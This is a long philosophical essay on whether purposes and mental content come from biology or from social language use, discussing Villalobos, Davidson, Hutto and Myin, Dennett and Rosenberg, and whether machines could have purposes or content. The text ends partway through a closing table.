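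After a flight or two, Ana and Tomas's movements fit together. Ana says "hup" as she braces for each step, and Tomas has come to lower his foot when he hears it. They are now communicating in Maturana's sense. Only a sound has passed between them, and Tomas responds to it this way because of the stairs they have already come down together. A friend who took over his end would hear the same sound but trip, because he hasn't had that practice with Ana.

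Ana has been saying "hup" at each stair so that Tomas knows to step down. On the landing she says it out of habit, and he lowers his foot for a step that isn't there. He stops, says "hup" himself, shakes his head and slides his shoe along the flat floor. Ana nods, and after that she says it only at steps. Tomas said "hup" to change how the two of them used it. In Maturana's theory, language begins when individuals coordinate how they coordinate, as Ana and Tomas did here.

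Villalobos calls this step recursion, meaning that an operation applies to its own result. (Linguists use the word for putting one clause inside another.) For example, taking the square root of 256 and then the root of each result gives 16, 4 and 2, whereas taking the root of 256 three separate times gives 16 each time. He also describes a toy robot that kicks its legs while somebody holds it in the air. On the floor the same kicks make it walk, because each kick starts from where the last one left the robot. Nothing inside the robot has changed, and the walking takes place between the robot and the floor. He thinks language similarly takes place between speakers and not in their brains, although nobody can speak without a brain.

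Villalobos then uses recursion to explain representation. Fire causes smoke whether or not anybody is there, but smoke stands for fire only if somebody interprets it that way. So a representation needs an interpreter, and he hypothesizes that organisms become interpreters by taking part in recursive communication, much as a piece of wood becomes a pawn by entering a game of chess. After that they can't help interpreting, so they take smoke to mean danger and even think that a dog at the door is telling them to take it out.

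However, it isn't clear why acting *on* a coordination should amount to saying something *about* it. In Ashby's ultrastable machines, the second feedback loop acts on the first, but Villalobos doesn't think the second is about the first. He illustrates recursion with a sentence that counts the nouns in another sentence, "Mary met a new boyfriend". But that sentence was already about Mary before anybody counted its nouns, whereas Ana's first "hup" was supposed to be about nothing.

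Animals also seem to coordinate about their coordination. Before a play fight, a dog often crouches on its front legs with its rump in the air, and the other dog then responds to its bites as play. The crouch affects how the dogs coordinate everything that follows. Villalobos says that animals don't develop recursive communication by themselves, though he allows that apes trained by people manage a little, with difficulty. If the crouch counts as recursive communication, he has to say either that dogs have a little language, and so a little content, or that content takes more than recursion.

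### Speech turned inward

Speech is public and thought is private, so Villalobos adds a step from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which children first use speech with other people and later on themselves. On Villalobos's reading, turning speech inward creates the privacy of thought rather than moving speech into a private space that already existed. Two spies who agree on a code similarly create a conversation that nobody else can follow.

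Speech also gets shorter as it becomes inner speech. Someone who is asked the time says "five", not "the time is five". Old friends can often communicate with a look because they share so much experience. When you talk to yourself, you already have the context, so you can leave out almost everything. Villalobos thinks that the grammar eventually disappears and the meaning stays, and he compares the result to a butterfly, which doesn't look like the caterpillar it came from.

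This would explain why most thinking doesn't feel like talking. But thinking would feel the same if it had never been connected to talking, so the hypothesis is hard to test. Vygotsky observed that children talk to themselves more when a task gets difficult, which suggests that speech helps them think. He also believed that thought and speech have separate roots, and that chimpanzees show thought without speech when they solve problems with tools. Villalobos could reply that solving a problem needn't involve content. But then Vygotsky's work supports only Villalobos's account of how speech changes thinking, not his claim that content begins with speech.

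Villalobos also mentions feral children, who he says communicate well enough but never learn to do so recursively. These children went without human care as well as language, so they are poor evidence for what language alone contributes. In his conclusion, he calls his ideas on the subject vague and mostly made of metaphors and analogies, and he says it isn't at all clear where mental activity takes place if not in the brain.

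### What the landing adds

A more serious gap is that the account leaves out error. Villalobos notes that philosophers often require a mental state to be able to misrepresent things, but he omits this requirement because being about something is enough for his purposes. It isn't enough for content that can be true or false. When Tomas slid his shoe along the floor, he changed a habit and also showed Ana what was wrong with her "hup".

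The philosopher Donald Davidson built his account of thought around a situation he called triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. The thing and the two creatures form the triangle.

Davidson uses the triangle to work out what a response is about. When Ana says "hup", the causes include the step, the light that comes from it, the signals in her optic nerve and the builder who put the step there. Tomas responds to the step, with his foot, but not to her optic nerve. Davidson takes the nearest cause the two responses share, here the step. This is a good way to determine how far along the causal chain the object lies. It is less useful for determining whether Ana takes the object as a step, as a drop or as the thing Tomas tripped on last week, and Davidson thinks that two creatures need language to settle that.

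The triangle also makes error possible. If Ana were alone and said "hup" on the landing, we could call it a mistake, but we could equally say that she says "hup" at both steps and landings. With Tomas there, her response can fail to fit his, and both of them can notice. Davidson thought that nobody has beliefs without some idea that beliefs can be false, and that this idea comes from communicating with somebody else about a shared world.

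Disagreement alone doesn't amount to error, though. Two linked smoke alarms on one ceiling respond to a common cause and to each other, and one may sound when the other doesn't, but neither believes anything. Davidson could agree, because he presents the triangle as necessary for thought, not sufficient. People can also agree and both be wrong. If the carpet on the landing looked like a step, Ana might say "hup" and Tomas might nod, but the floor would still be flat. So agreement can't be their only standard, and they also have to correct their judgments by checking the floor.

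Davidson and Villalobos differ mainly over whether the surroundings help fix meaning. Davidson makes the floor one corner of the triangle, so it helps fix what "hup" means. In Villalobos's account, the surroundings only trigger changes, and meaning depends on how the speakers coordinate with each other. If Ana and Tomas both started saying "hup" on landings, Villalobos would have trouble explaining whether they had changed the meaning or were making the same mistake. But he tries to explain how thought arose by starting from organisms that have none, whereas Davidson sets out conditions for thought and doubts that anybody can fully describe its origin without already assuming some thought.

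### Do practices need thinkers already?

To correct Ana, Tomas has to hear what she said, remember when she usually says it and want her to stop saying it on landings. If hearing, remembering and wanting already have content, then the practice can't be where content comes from. Hutto and Myin reduce the difficulty to three statements:

1. Taking part in a social practice requires cognition.
2. Cognition entails intentionality.
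3. Intentionality entails content.

Together, these claims make any social account of the origin of content circular. Hutto and Myin reject the third, since they think an animal can be directed at things without having content. Villalobos denies that animals are directed at anything, so he has to reject the second instead and say that organisms enter a practice through coupling alone. Similarly, *Not thinking about the same thing. Enactivism, pragmatism and intentionality* (2025) finds reasons in the pragmatist tradition not to treat intentionality as a basic property of cognition.

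Either answer needs an explanation of how creatures without content come to behave alike. In Hutto and Satne's account, as Kiverstein and Rietveld describe it, evolution and learning set an animal up to respond to certain things, and social animals can also set one another up. A parent who pulls a toddler away from a stove every time sets the toddler up to keep clear of it, even if the toddler doesn't understand a rule. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has a fuller account, in which human beings came to have contentful thoughts because they were unusually inclined to cooperate and able to learn from their culture. Satne's *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking* (2016) discusses the suspicion that such accounts are also circular.

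Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, objects that Hutto and his colleagues assume that creatures can get from directedness to content, without explaining in any detail how the creatures recognise one another, how they come to conform or how one stage leads to the next. As a possible basis for a solution, he starts from ecological psychology, which studies how animals perceive possibilities for action, and combines it with a "non-descriptive" view of social norms. On this view, roughly, calling something correct isn't reporting one more fact about it.

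The objection is fair, because rejecting one of the three statements removes the contradiction without explaining how content arose. When a puppy bites too hard, its mother may snap at it, and it bites more gently afterwards. The snap changes the puppy's behaviour, but neither animal has to think the bite was *incorrect*. A social account of content has to explain how creatures went from snapping at a bite to treating a word as wrong.

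Critics also say that if the hard problem defeats biological theories of content, it must defeat social theories too. Roberts complains more mildly that Hutto and Myin demand a great deal of their rivals but say very little about how language produces content. Hutto and Myin answer that they can draw on more sciences than their rivals do, including anthropology and developmental psychology. Those sciences will help only if they can explain how people come to hold their claims to a standard beyond agreement, since a whole village can agree that its well is clean and still fall ill. Hutto and Myin think that language users bind themselves to such standards, so the villagers could all come to admit they were wrong about the well. This is a very good description of what has to be explained, but it doesn't yet explain how language makes it possible.

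### Jays and babies

Animals without language do things that seem to require thought. Nicola Clayton and her colleagues let scrub jays hide crickets in one side of a tray of sand and peanuts in the other. The birds preferred crickets, which were still fresh after one day but had rotted after four. On the first two trials with a four-day wait, most of the jays searched for crickets first, but from the third trial on, they all went to the peanuts first. When the wait was only one day, most still went to the crickets.

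The jays couldn't see what was under the sand, and the tray presumably looked much the same after four days as after one. So something in each bird must have kept track of what it had hidden, where and how long ago. Some philosophers argue that this requires content, because the bird treats the same crickets as fresh at one time and rotten at another. They add that the jays learned from being wrong, which makes sense only if there was something for them to be wrong about.

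Villalobos would answer, as he does for memory in general, that only the present state of the animal's nervous system acts. Hiding food leaves a trace in the jay that changes over the days, and digging up rotten crickets alters how that trace affects its search. Hutto and Myin even accept that animals may use inner stand-ins for absent things, but deny that a stand-in has to be true or false.

Everything the jays did is consistent with both these replies and the view that jays have content. The two sides disagree about what it takes to be wrong. The jays were wrong about the crickets if being wrong only requires that a creature's inner record doesn't match the sand and that the creature changes the record as a result. Davidson also requires the creature to grasp that it was wrong, and the experiment doesn't show that the jays did. His requirement is demanding, and one could keep his view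 of human thought while allowing jays a simpler sort of content, which can be accurate or inaccurate although jays never consider whether it is.

Babies raise the same question. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen, and let them watch a hand put a second doll there. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. This suggests that they expected two, long before they could talk. Hutto and Satne can reply that a baby may be ready for two dolls without representing that there are two. Unlike jays, babies grow up among people who talk to them and respond to what they do. So they are a stronger counterexample to Villalobos, who ties content to language, than to someone who ties it to social life more generally.

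### Did representation come before speech?

Kim Sterelny doesn't accept that our ancestors had only contentless directedness until language gave them content. In *Content, Control and Display* (2015), he suggests that representations first became more complex as a way of controlling one's own behaviour. People then benefited from predicting what others would do, especially when they cooperated, and they began to use these control structures as public signals too. For example, a hunter who has worked out how to drive a deer along a stream can show his partner the plan. Showing it gives him a reason to keep to it, which also makes him easier to predict. Sterelny calls this effect "mindshaping".

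In a related objection, Coelho Mollo (2015) argues in *Being Clear on Content* that cognitive science depends on a kind of representational content that needn't belong to any belief or desire, and that Hutto and Satne leave no room for it. For example, a psychologist might say that a rat has an inner map of a maze with one wall in the wrong place. This would explain why the rat detours around empty space there and runs straight everywhere else.

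Villalobos would again say that the past has merely changed the animal's nervous system, and that the map belongs to the psychologist. Hutto and Satne could say that the rat's inner structure fits the maze badly at one point, as an unfinished key fits its lock, without being false. But the rat also uses this structure to choose a route to that part of the maze while it is still far away, whereas a key does nothing until it is in the lock. This makes the structure more like a map than a key, and we do describe maps as wrong.

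Other critics think it is a mistake to split intentionality into two kinds, because evolution works gradually. Hutto and Myin reply that evolution can be continuous even if social practices changed minds a great deal. Kiverstein and Rietveld prefer not to make the division. In their view, people and other animals share a skilled openness to what their surroundings offer, and questions of truth arise in some human activities, such as science and the law, because getting things right matters there.

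If Sterelny is right, content came before language, and Villalobos has the order wrong. Language would still have made a large difference, because a rat with a bad map can correct it only after running into trouble, while Ana and Tomas can stop on the landing and find out which of them is right.

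## The objection that projecting a purpose already takes a mind

Anyone who says that a bacterium swims in order to feed is thinking about the bacterium. So even if the bacterium has no purpose of its own, there has to be an observer whose thoughts are about something. One can turn this into an argument against the view that observers supply all intentionality:

1. Ascribing a purpose or a belief to something means thinking about it, so every ascriber has intentionality.
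2. Nothing has intentionality unless somebody ascribes it.
3. So every ascriber needs an earlier ascriber.
4. The chain of ascribers can't run back for ever, because the universe once contained nobody who could ascribe anything.
5. So some intentionality exists without anyone ascribing it.

Step 3 ignores the possibility that two people ascribe intentionality to each other, but that doesn't help, because each would already need intentionality to ascribe it to the other. The conclusion contradicts premise 2, and hardly anyone doubts premise 4, so anyone replying to the argument has to reject premise 1 or premise 2.

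Premise 2 is a much stronger claim than that observers project purposes onto bacteria. Someone can accept the whole argument and still think that bacteria have only projected purposes, while people's thoughts are about things whether or not anyone says so. Searle accepts the argument's conclusion, since he thinks that people's thoughts have original intentionality. This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain how a thought comes to be about something. *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* gives the example of hearing a siren as coming from a certain direction, and raises the question of what makes that experience refer to that direction.

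### Observers who begin with language

Maturana and Villalobos also have to reject premise 2, but only for creatures with language. Villalobos says that nothing else can be an observer, and he uses his account of language to explain where observers come from. The first speakers didn't need anyone to interpret them, because they became interpreters by coordinating how they coordinated. Before that, bacteria swam towards sugar, but there were no observers to attribute a purpose to them.

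Maturana noticed a similar regress in theories of language. If language evolved as a system of symbols for passing on information, our ancestors must already have been able to use one thing to denote another, which is the ability we wanted to explain. He suggests instead that the earliest signals only turned a listener towards something the listener could then deal with, much as a cry can make other monkeys look up even if it doesn't name an eagle.

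Maturana's explanation of the observer in *Biology of Cognition* avoids the circle less well. He says an organism becomes an observer by producing representations of its interactions, interacting with those representations, and so on without limit. But he also says that when we talk of representation, we are describing a correspondence that an observer sees between nerve activity and something else. If there are no representations until somebody sees such a correspondence, they can't explain how the first observer arose. Maturana could drop representations and speak only of nerve activity that acts on other nerve activity, but he would then have to explain why this produces an observer and not just more nerve activity.

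He also thinks that thinking doesn't depend on language, which makes it awkward for Villalobos to rely on him. His evidence comes from people with split brains, whose non-speaking half still does what an observer would call abstract thinking. Villalobos could answer that these people learned to talk before surgeons divided their brains, so the non-speaking half had years of contact with language.

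### A stance that nobody has to take

Dennett rejects premise 2 because he thinks a system can have beliefs without anyone actually ascribing them to it. A cliff can be climbable before anybody climbs it. Similarly, an animal could have had beliefs a million years ago if someone taking the intentional stance *would* have predicted its behaviour well.

Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, argues that this answer is circular. We can explain what climbing is without mentioning climbable cliffs. But Dennett explains adopting the stance as treating something as having beliefs and desires, and he also says that we can discern beliefs only by adopting the stance. Somebody who didn't already understand the stance would learn nothing from this explanation. Calling the stance a way of predicting behaviour doesn't help, since there are other ways of predicting behaviour.

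Slors develops an alternative from Hutto and Satne's work. He thinks people adopt the intentional stance by taking part in a social practice. They learn to say "she thinks it's going to rain" when a woman takes her umbrella, and to expect certain other things of her afterward. In principle, one could describe what they do without using the concept of belief. Because the stance depends on this practice, only humans can adopt it, whereas Dennett credits many other mammals and some birds with it. Slors allows that animals do something simpler, such as distinguishing a moving animal from rustling leaves.

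Slors also gives a different reason for treating beliefs as more than a way of talking. Dennett relies on real patterns in behaviour, which Slors observes have left many philosophers unconvinced. Slors instead relies on Ur-intentionality, which exists whether or not anyone ascribes it. He thinks the same basic mechanism is at work whether evolution sets a frog up to respond to flies or other people set a child up to respond to words. In his view, talk of beliefs describes the complicated ways in which people respond to things, but beliefs aren't separate parts of the machinery that makes people act. So Slors rejects premise 2 for Ur-intentionality and keeps it for beliefs.

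This lets researchers study how people use words such as "believes" and "wants". But Slors hasn't given the description that would remove the circle, and he would include in it the difference in "direction of fit" between beliefs and desires. That already sounds like a fact about content, since a belief is supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to match a desire.

Ur-intentionality also seems unlikely to support everything we ascribe to people. Suppose a diner believes her soup is vegetarian. Being set up to respond to soup may make her really directed at the soup, but "vegetarian" could still be only our description of how she responds. Strict naturalists can't use this solution at all, because they deny that Ur-intentionality exists.

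### No content at all

Rosenberg (2015), in *The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion*, rejects premise 1. He agrees that ascribing beliefs seems to require thoughts with content. But he is an eliminativist about content, so he thinks that neither we nor the people we interpret have such thoughts. In his view, we ascribe content to others because it helps us predict them, and we mistake what goes on in our own consciousness for thoughts about things.

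His main argument is another regress, this time inside the head. Suppose a circuit in your brain stores the information that Paris is the capital of France. If it is about Paris because a second circuit interprets it, the second circuit has to be about both the first circuit and Paris, so we now have to explain what two circuits are about instead of one. He concludes that brain circuits can't get their content from interpretation.

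Natural selection might determine what a belief is about instead, but Rosenberg, like Hutto and Myin, thinks that selection isn't precise enough. When somebody first sees a currawong, an Australian bird that looks like a crow, her history fits both the false belief "that's a crow" and the true belief "that's a crow or a currawong". Her history rules out "that's a snake", so one might say that her belief is imprecise. Rosenberg replies that even a long list of alternatives is a definite content, and that nothing in her brain or her past determines which content her belief has.

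Rosenberg has a good explanation of why people would ascribe content even if there were none. Our ancestors on the African savanna had to compete with much larger animals, first for carcasses and later as hunters, and they could only do this together. Treating one another as having goals helped them cooperate. Gestures and grunts became conventions, much like driving on the left, and eventually language. Rosenberg calls the result a quick and dirty solution, and complains that it predicts people no better today than it did in Homer's time. He also argues that nothing in Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, had original intentionality, so he sees no reason why its programmers' brains should need any. But the fact that a machine can do without original intentionality doesn't show that people lack it.

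Van Woudenberg (2020), in *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science*, points out that some dualists share Rosenberg's premise that neural circuits can't have content. They infer that the mind isn't physical, whereas Rosenberg infers that it has no content. The premise alone doesn't favour either conclusion, and a reader who finds both incredible has a reason to doubt the premise.

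The best-known objection to eliminativism is that it refutes itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that a similar view presupposes misjudgements, which are themselves mental states. If we mistake our inner states for thoughts about things, we seem to have a false belief about those states. Rosenberg could describe the mistake without content, perhaps as a habit of producing sentences like "I'm thinking about Paris". But then "there is no content" is also a sentence that people produce, and he needs some way to say that it is true. In a 2015 paper, he admits that this is a very large problem and says he can solve it, though not in that paper. He returns to self-refutation and theories of truth in *How to be an Eliminativist* (2022). *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* defends eliminativism by questioning Descartes'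 view that we cannot doubt that we have thoughts about things. Even if we can doubt it, we still don't know how to state the alternative.

### The speaker is a mechanism too

Villalobos escapes the regress because he thinks content really arises among speakers. He has more trouble explaining why his argument about frogs doesn't also apply to speakers. He and Abramova say the frog only appears to be directed at flies, because its wiring and evolution explain why its tongue meets them. But Ana's nervous system and the stairs she has already come down with Tomas explain why she says "hup" at each step, so by the same reasoning her "hup" isn't about the step.

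Villalobos can't reply that speakers are exempt from mechanism. Maturana writes that whatever applies to living systems also applies to the observer, and he describes thinking as a deterministic process in the nervous system. Abramova and Villalobos agree that the observer is subject to natural laws. So if knowing the mechanism rules out the frog's directedness, it should also rule out Ana's content. If Ana does have content, knowing the mechanism isn't enough to show that frogs have no purposes and aren't directed at anything.

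One consistent answer is to follow Rosenberg and give up content in speakers as well. But the projection view would then have nobody to do the projecting. Villalobos calls it an accounting error to ascribe purposes to organisms, and an error requires somebody who gets something wrong. Similarly, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal, and look unequal only to somebody who sees them. A strict naturalist who gave up content could say that people produce the word "purpose" when they watch frogs, but would still have to explain what makes the word false of a frog.

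Villalobos could instead argue that we can explain everything a frog does without mentioning directedness but can't explain a conversation without mentioning content, which would be a good reason to treat them differently. But he holds that a system's structure, together with whatever triggers changes in it, accounts for everything the system does, including everything Ana and Tomas do. If content can explain what they do even though their nerves and muscles determine every movement, a goal might explain what a rat does in the same way. He would then have to compare the explanations case by case, and could no longer reject goals just because organisms are deterministic.

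### Content between speakers

Villalobos's comparison of language with the toy robot's walking suggests a better answer. The walking takes place between the robot and the floor, and he could say that content likewise belongs to the relation between Ana and Tomas, not to either of them. If so, we shouldn't expect to find content, or to explain it away, by studying one nervous system.

This answer allows content to be real, but it weakens the argument that the frog's directedness is only an appearance. The robot's walking is deterministic and has no purpose, and we know exactly how it works, yet Villalobos doesn't call it an appearance. He points out that walking can leave a trail in the dust, which kicking in the air can't. So a relation can be real and have effects even when we know the mechanism behind it. Hutto and Satne can then say that directedness is a relation between frogs and flies,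 so not finding it in the frog's nervous system would no longer count against them.

The answer also has trouble with people who are alone. Villalobos says that nobody could develop language alone on an island. But suppose that a woman who has talked all her life is the only survivor of a shipwreck, and that she thinks about her sister. There is nobody for the content of her thought to lie between. Villalobos has three options:

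- Her thought has no content until she meets somebody. This is hard to believe, and it doesn't fit his own view that people turn speech inward and go on thinking in private.
- Her thought has content because of how her brain is now. But then one person can have content by herself, and he has let back in the internal representations he rejects.
- Her thought has content because of the conversations she used to have. He says that a rat's earlier runs through a maze have no "operational presence" in what it does now, and the same should go for her conversations. They could still determine what her thought is about without acting on her today, much as a stone's past makes it a fossil. But then the frog's ancestry could make it directed at flies in the same way.

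Villalobos could drop his appeal to mechanism and rely only on his claim that a representation needs an interpreter. Ana is an interpreter and the frog isn't, so her "hup" can have content while nothing in the frog does. This passes the consistency test, since it treats both of them as mechanisms. But he would have to show that taking part in language makes somebody an interpreter. He would also have no argument against purposes unless he added that a system can pursue a goal only if it represents the goal. Hutto and Satne reject that assumption, and so would anyone who thinks an autopilot's setting is enough for it to pursue a goal.

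## Whether a machine must be alive to have purposes or content

People who deny that machines have purposes often say that a machine only does what its construction makes it do. Villalobos says the same of organisms. If he is right that observers merely ascribe purposes to living things, a mouse has no real purposes either, so lacking them can't be what distinguishes a robot from a mouse. He also claims that content comes from language and social coupling. If so, a machine would have to take part in a language to have content, but it wouldn't obviously have to be alive.

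### From organisms to machines

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Organisms and machines are both structure-determined systems.
2. Observers project purposes onto organisms, and these purposes play no part in how organisms work.
3. So a lack of real purposes doesn't distinguish machines from organisms.
4. Content comes from taking part in language.
5. So a machine that took part in language would have content, whether or not it was alive.

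Maturana accepts the first step, because he thinks every physical system is structure-determined. Villalobos uses the word "machine" for organisms too. He describes a dog that runs away at the sound of an engine because a car hit it six months ago. A molecule-by-molecule copy of the dog would also run away, although no car had ever hit the copy. By the same reasoning, the fact that somebody assembled a robot last week makes no difference to how it works now.

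The third step doesn't give machines any purposes. If none of a club's members can swim, the club can't fairly reject an applicant for being unable to swim, but he still can't swim. The club might also have some other reason to reject him.

Someone who thinks natural selection or closure gives organisms purposes of their own will reject the second step. Dennett would probably accept part of it, but he could add that talk of purposes saves far more work with a mouse than with a toaster. That would distinguish a mouse from a toaster, but not from a robot that got around obstacles as well as a mouse does.

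Villalobos makes an exception for human beings, who he says have interests and purposes as part of the mental life that comes with language. So the third step applies only to organisms without language. On his view, then, a machine that really took part in a language might acquire purposes along with content.

### Is language only for living things?

Villalobos himself ties language to life. He calls a bacterium's adjustment to the water around it first-order coupling. Second-order coupling is between cells, which sometimes fit together so closely that they form a multicellular animal. Third-order coupling is between multicellular animals, such as ants in a colony or wolves in a pack. He defines social systems as "third-order biological unities" and treats language as one of the things they do. By this definition a computer can't belong to a social system, so nothing it does counts as taking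 part in language.

He argues that language is biological because living beings do it, and whatever living beings do is biological. This is true of language as we know it, but it doesn't show that nothing else could use language. Arithmetic would be biological in the same sense, yet pocket calculators can add. His own toy robot is another counterexample. Animals walked long before there were robots, yet he says the robot walks too and is structurally coupled to the ground.

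Life also plays no part in his explanation of how an organism becomes an interpreter. In his comparison with a chess pawn, a bottle cap could serve as the pawn as well as a piece of wood could.

Villalobos could point out that even apes manage only a little recursive communication, and only after long training by people. A machine trained to talk might be a marginal case too. But he also says that each of us joined a language that already existed, so a speaker needn't be able to invent one. He might also answer that language helps living beings conserve their adaptation, and that machines have nothing to conserve. However, by Maturana's definition even a rusting iron bowl adapts. Villalobos therefore assumes the restriction to living things, and to argue for it he would have to explain why it matters to a conversation that the speakers can die.

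### A Turing machine and its tape

Enactivists usually say that computers lack the autonomy of living things. Evan Thompson contrasts a cell or an ant colony, which determines its own behaviour, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, test this contrast on a Turing machine, the very simple computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. They use three enactivist conditions for autonomy: operational closure, self-determination and precariousness.

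A Turing machine has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and rules that determine what the head writes and where it moves. Textbooks usually treat the tape as part of the machine, like a computer's memory. But Turing modelled the machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so Villalobos and Dewhurst treat the tape as the machine's surroundings, like the person's paper.

Suppose the head stays on one square and has a single rule, to replace 0 with 1 and 1 with 0. If the square starts at 0, it changes to 1, then back to 0, and so on, because the head always reads what it has just written. This is operational closure, a loop like that of a thermostat in the same house as its heater. Now suppose the head reads from one tape and writes on another. The first tape still has a 0 on it, so the head reads 0 and writes 1 at every step. This machine is open, because nothing it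 writes affects what it reads. The closed machine is a better example of closure than a frog is, because if nobody else writes on the tape, every change on it comes from the machine.

Villalobos and Dewhurst base self-determination on Maturana's principle that a system's own structure specifies its changes. For example, given a 0, one Turing machine might write a 1 and move up the tape, while another might leave the 0 alone and move down. They apply the principle even to a universal Turing machine, which seems to take instructions from outside because it can run any program on its tape. They argue that the same marks would have no such effect on a machine with different rules.

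This makes self-determination very easy to achieve. If every physical system is structure-determined, Thompson's cash machine counts as self-determining, and so does a marble table. Enactivists who want to exclude the cash machine need a stronger condition that doesn't also cut organisms off from the world. In *Living systems*, Villalobos and Ward find an internal tension in the enactivists' description of living beings as intentional systems directed at their environment. A system without inputs or outputs doesn't seem to be directed at anything outside itself.

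Precariousness is harder to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson call a process precarious if it would stop without the closed network it belongs to. A thermostat stops regulating the temperature when it is unplugged, but its electricity comes from outside and doesn't depend on how well it regulates. Designers usually keep a computer's power supply independent of its results too, so a program runs for just as long whether its answers are right or wrong.

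Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical fuel and computes where to find more, so its computing depends on fuel that the computing helps it find. They claim only that this dependence would give the machine some degree of precariousness, or something close to it. They don't discuss whether the machine would also have the norms and purposes that enactivists associate with precariousness.

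### Something to lose

Di Paolo and Thompson have a good reason to care about precariousness. If a calculator gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, the error matters to the person doing her accounts but not to the calculator. A bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way, however, will starve. So the bacterium's own needs seem to set a standard for how well it does, while the calculator's standard comes from its users.

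But risk isn't enough by itself. If an engineer fitted the calculator with a fuse that melted when it got a sum wrong, the calculator would last only as long as its arithmetic was right, but hardly anyone would say that it added correctly in order to survive. It would do nothing differently when it was about to make a mistake, whereas Di Paolo's adaptive systems respond as they approach their limits. The foraging machine could do this by turning back for fuel while it still had enough for the journey.

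That machine wouldn't count as alive, because it doesn't make its own parts. If need and adaptivity are enough for purposes, purposes don't require life. Mossio and Bich's closure account is stricter, because it requires the parts of a system to maintain one another, and finding fuel doesn't repair a wheel. A machine with parts that did repair one another would be much closer to a living thing, whatever it was made of. Strict naturalists would deny that even this machine had purposes, but they also deny that bacteria have them.

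### Brains and living bodies

Searle (1980) denies that ordinary computers have intentionality, but he doesn't require a machine to be alive to have it. He argues in *Minds, brains, and programs* that running a program is never enough for intentionality, because a person could carry out the same program and still lack the relevant intentionality. He thinks certain brain processes are enough, so any other mechanism that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He says that only a machine could think, but he counts brains as machines. An artificial device with the right causal powers would therefore think even if it wasn't alive. Being alive doesn't seem to be enough for thinking, since an oak presumably doesn't think.

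Searle intends his point about causal powers to be trivial, and it is, since whatever produces intentionality must have the power to produce it. It doesn't help an engineer decide what to copy. His disagreement with Villalobos is more substantial. Searle thinks the right brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, while Villalobos thinks that someone who has never taken part in language can't interpret anything, however healthy and powerful her brain is. If Searle is right, conversation can't give content to a machine that lacks the brain's causal powers.

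In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. This view concerns consciousness rather than purposes or content. Searle had used the name "biological naturalism" for a different view, that conscious states are irreducible higher-level properties of what goes on in the brain.

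Seth argues that we may not be able to separate what a brain does from what it is, the way we can separate a program from the computer that runs it. For example, a neuron may fire both to carry signals and to prevent damaging chemicals from building up. He also thinks that the brain predicts the state of the body to regulate it, and that emotions feel good or bad because they depend on these predictions. He adds that living cells continually rebuild themselves, which computers don't do.

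These reasons to doubt that a program could be conscious may not show that consciousness requires life. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. A machine that had them without being alive would be as good a candidate for consciousness as an organism. Seth himself says that life need not be carbon-based, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

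Seth's view doesn't settle whether machines have purposes or content. He takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in many environments and grants that computers can have some forms of it, so he doesn't seem to think that pursuing a goal requires life. To conclude that content requires life, one would also have to assume that only a conscious being can think about anything.

Seth distinguishes between simulating something and producing it. As he says, "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." But a computer can really play chess, because chess consists of moves and not of any particular material. If having a purpose consists in correcting one's course after a disturbance, a machine that makes the corrections has a purpose. If it requires parts that physically rebuild one another, a simulation of such a system doesn't have one, because simulated parts don't rebuild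 anything. On Villalobos's account, content is like chess in not depending on a particular material, which is another reason to doubt that he can restrict it to living things.

### A server, a robot and a synthetic cell

A server process that answers customers' questions affects what they type next, so it is part of a loop with its surroundings. But it isn't precarious, because its electricity supply doesn't depend on its answers, and another program can restart it if it crashes. Its owner could change this by charging for the answers and using only that money to pay for the server. Bad answers would then drive customers away and eventually shut the process down. This would make it precarious, like the foraging machine, although it still wouldn't build or repair the computer it ran on. On a social account of content, whether the process has content depends on whether its exchanges with customers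 amount to taking part in language, not on its finances.

A robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low responds before it reaches a limit, as Di Paolo requires. However, a flat battery doesn't destroy the robot, and somebody could recharge it a year later, whereas an animal whose metabolism stops for that long usually decays. But tardigrades, tiny animals that live in damp moss, can dry out until their metabolism almost stops, and they revive when they get wet. Nobody would conclude from this that tardigrades have no purposes, so being able to restart can't be what rules out purposes in a robot. A better reason to deny that the robot has purposes is that its wheels and sensors don't maintain one another, as the organs of an active tardigrade do.

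A synthetic cell made from scratch would produce its own parts and boundary. It would be both alive and an artefact, so a machine could also be a living thing. According to Seth, synthetic biologists had so far only modified existing cells. On the closure account, a cell made from scratch would have purposes as soon as its parts began to maintain one another. On Millikan's account, it could at first have only the functions it derived from its makers' intentions, and its descendants would get functions of their own by inheriting parts that had helped earlier cells survive. On Villalobos's account, it wouldn't have content because it couldn't talk, so being alive might give a thing purposes without giving it content.

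### Four combinations

Life could still be necessary for content indirectly. Taking part in language involves correcting other people and accepting correction, which might require wanting to get something right. If wanting requires real purposes, and only living things have those, then only living things can be speakers. Villalobos can't argue this way, because he thinks purposes come with language and so can't be needed beforehand. People who believe organisms have real purposes can make this argument, but they have to defend both steps.

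In the table, "biological" content means content that requires either life or the causal powers of a brain, and "social" content means content that comes from taking part in language.

| Purposes of organisms | Content | What follows for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Biological | A machine with the right organisation or history could have purposes. It would also need life or a brain's causal powers for anything it said to have content of its own. |
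| Real | Social | A machine could have purposes without content, as a synthetic cell might. It could have content without being alive, unless speakers need purposes that only living things have. Hutto and Satne's view of organisms is close to this. |
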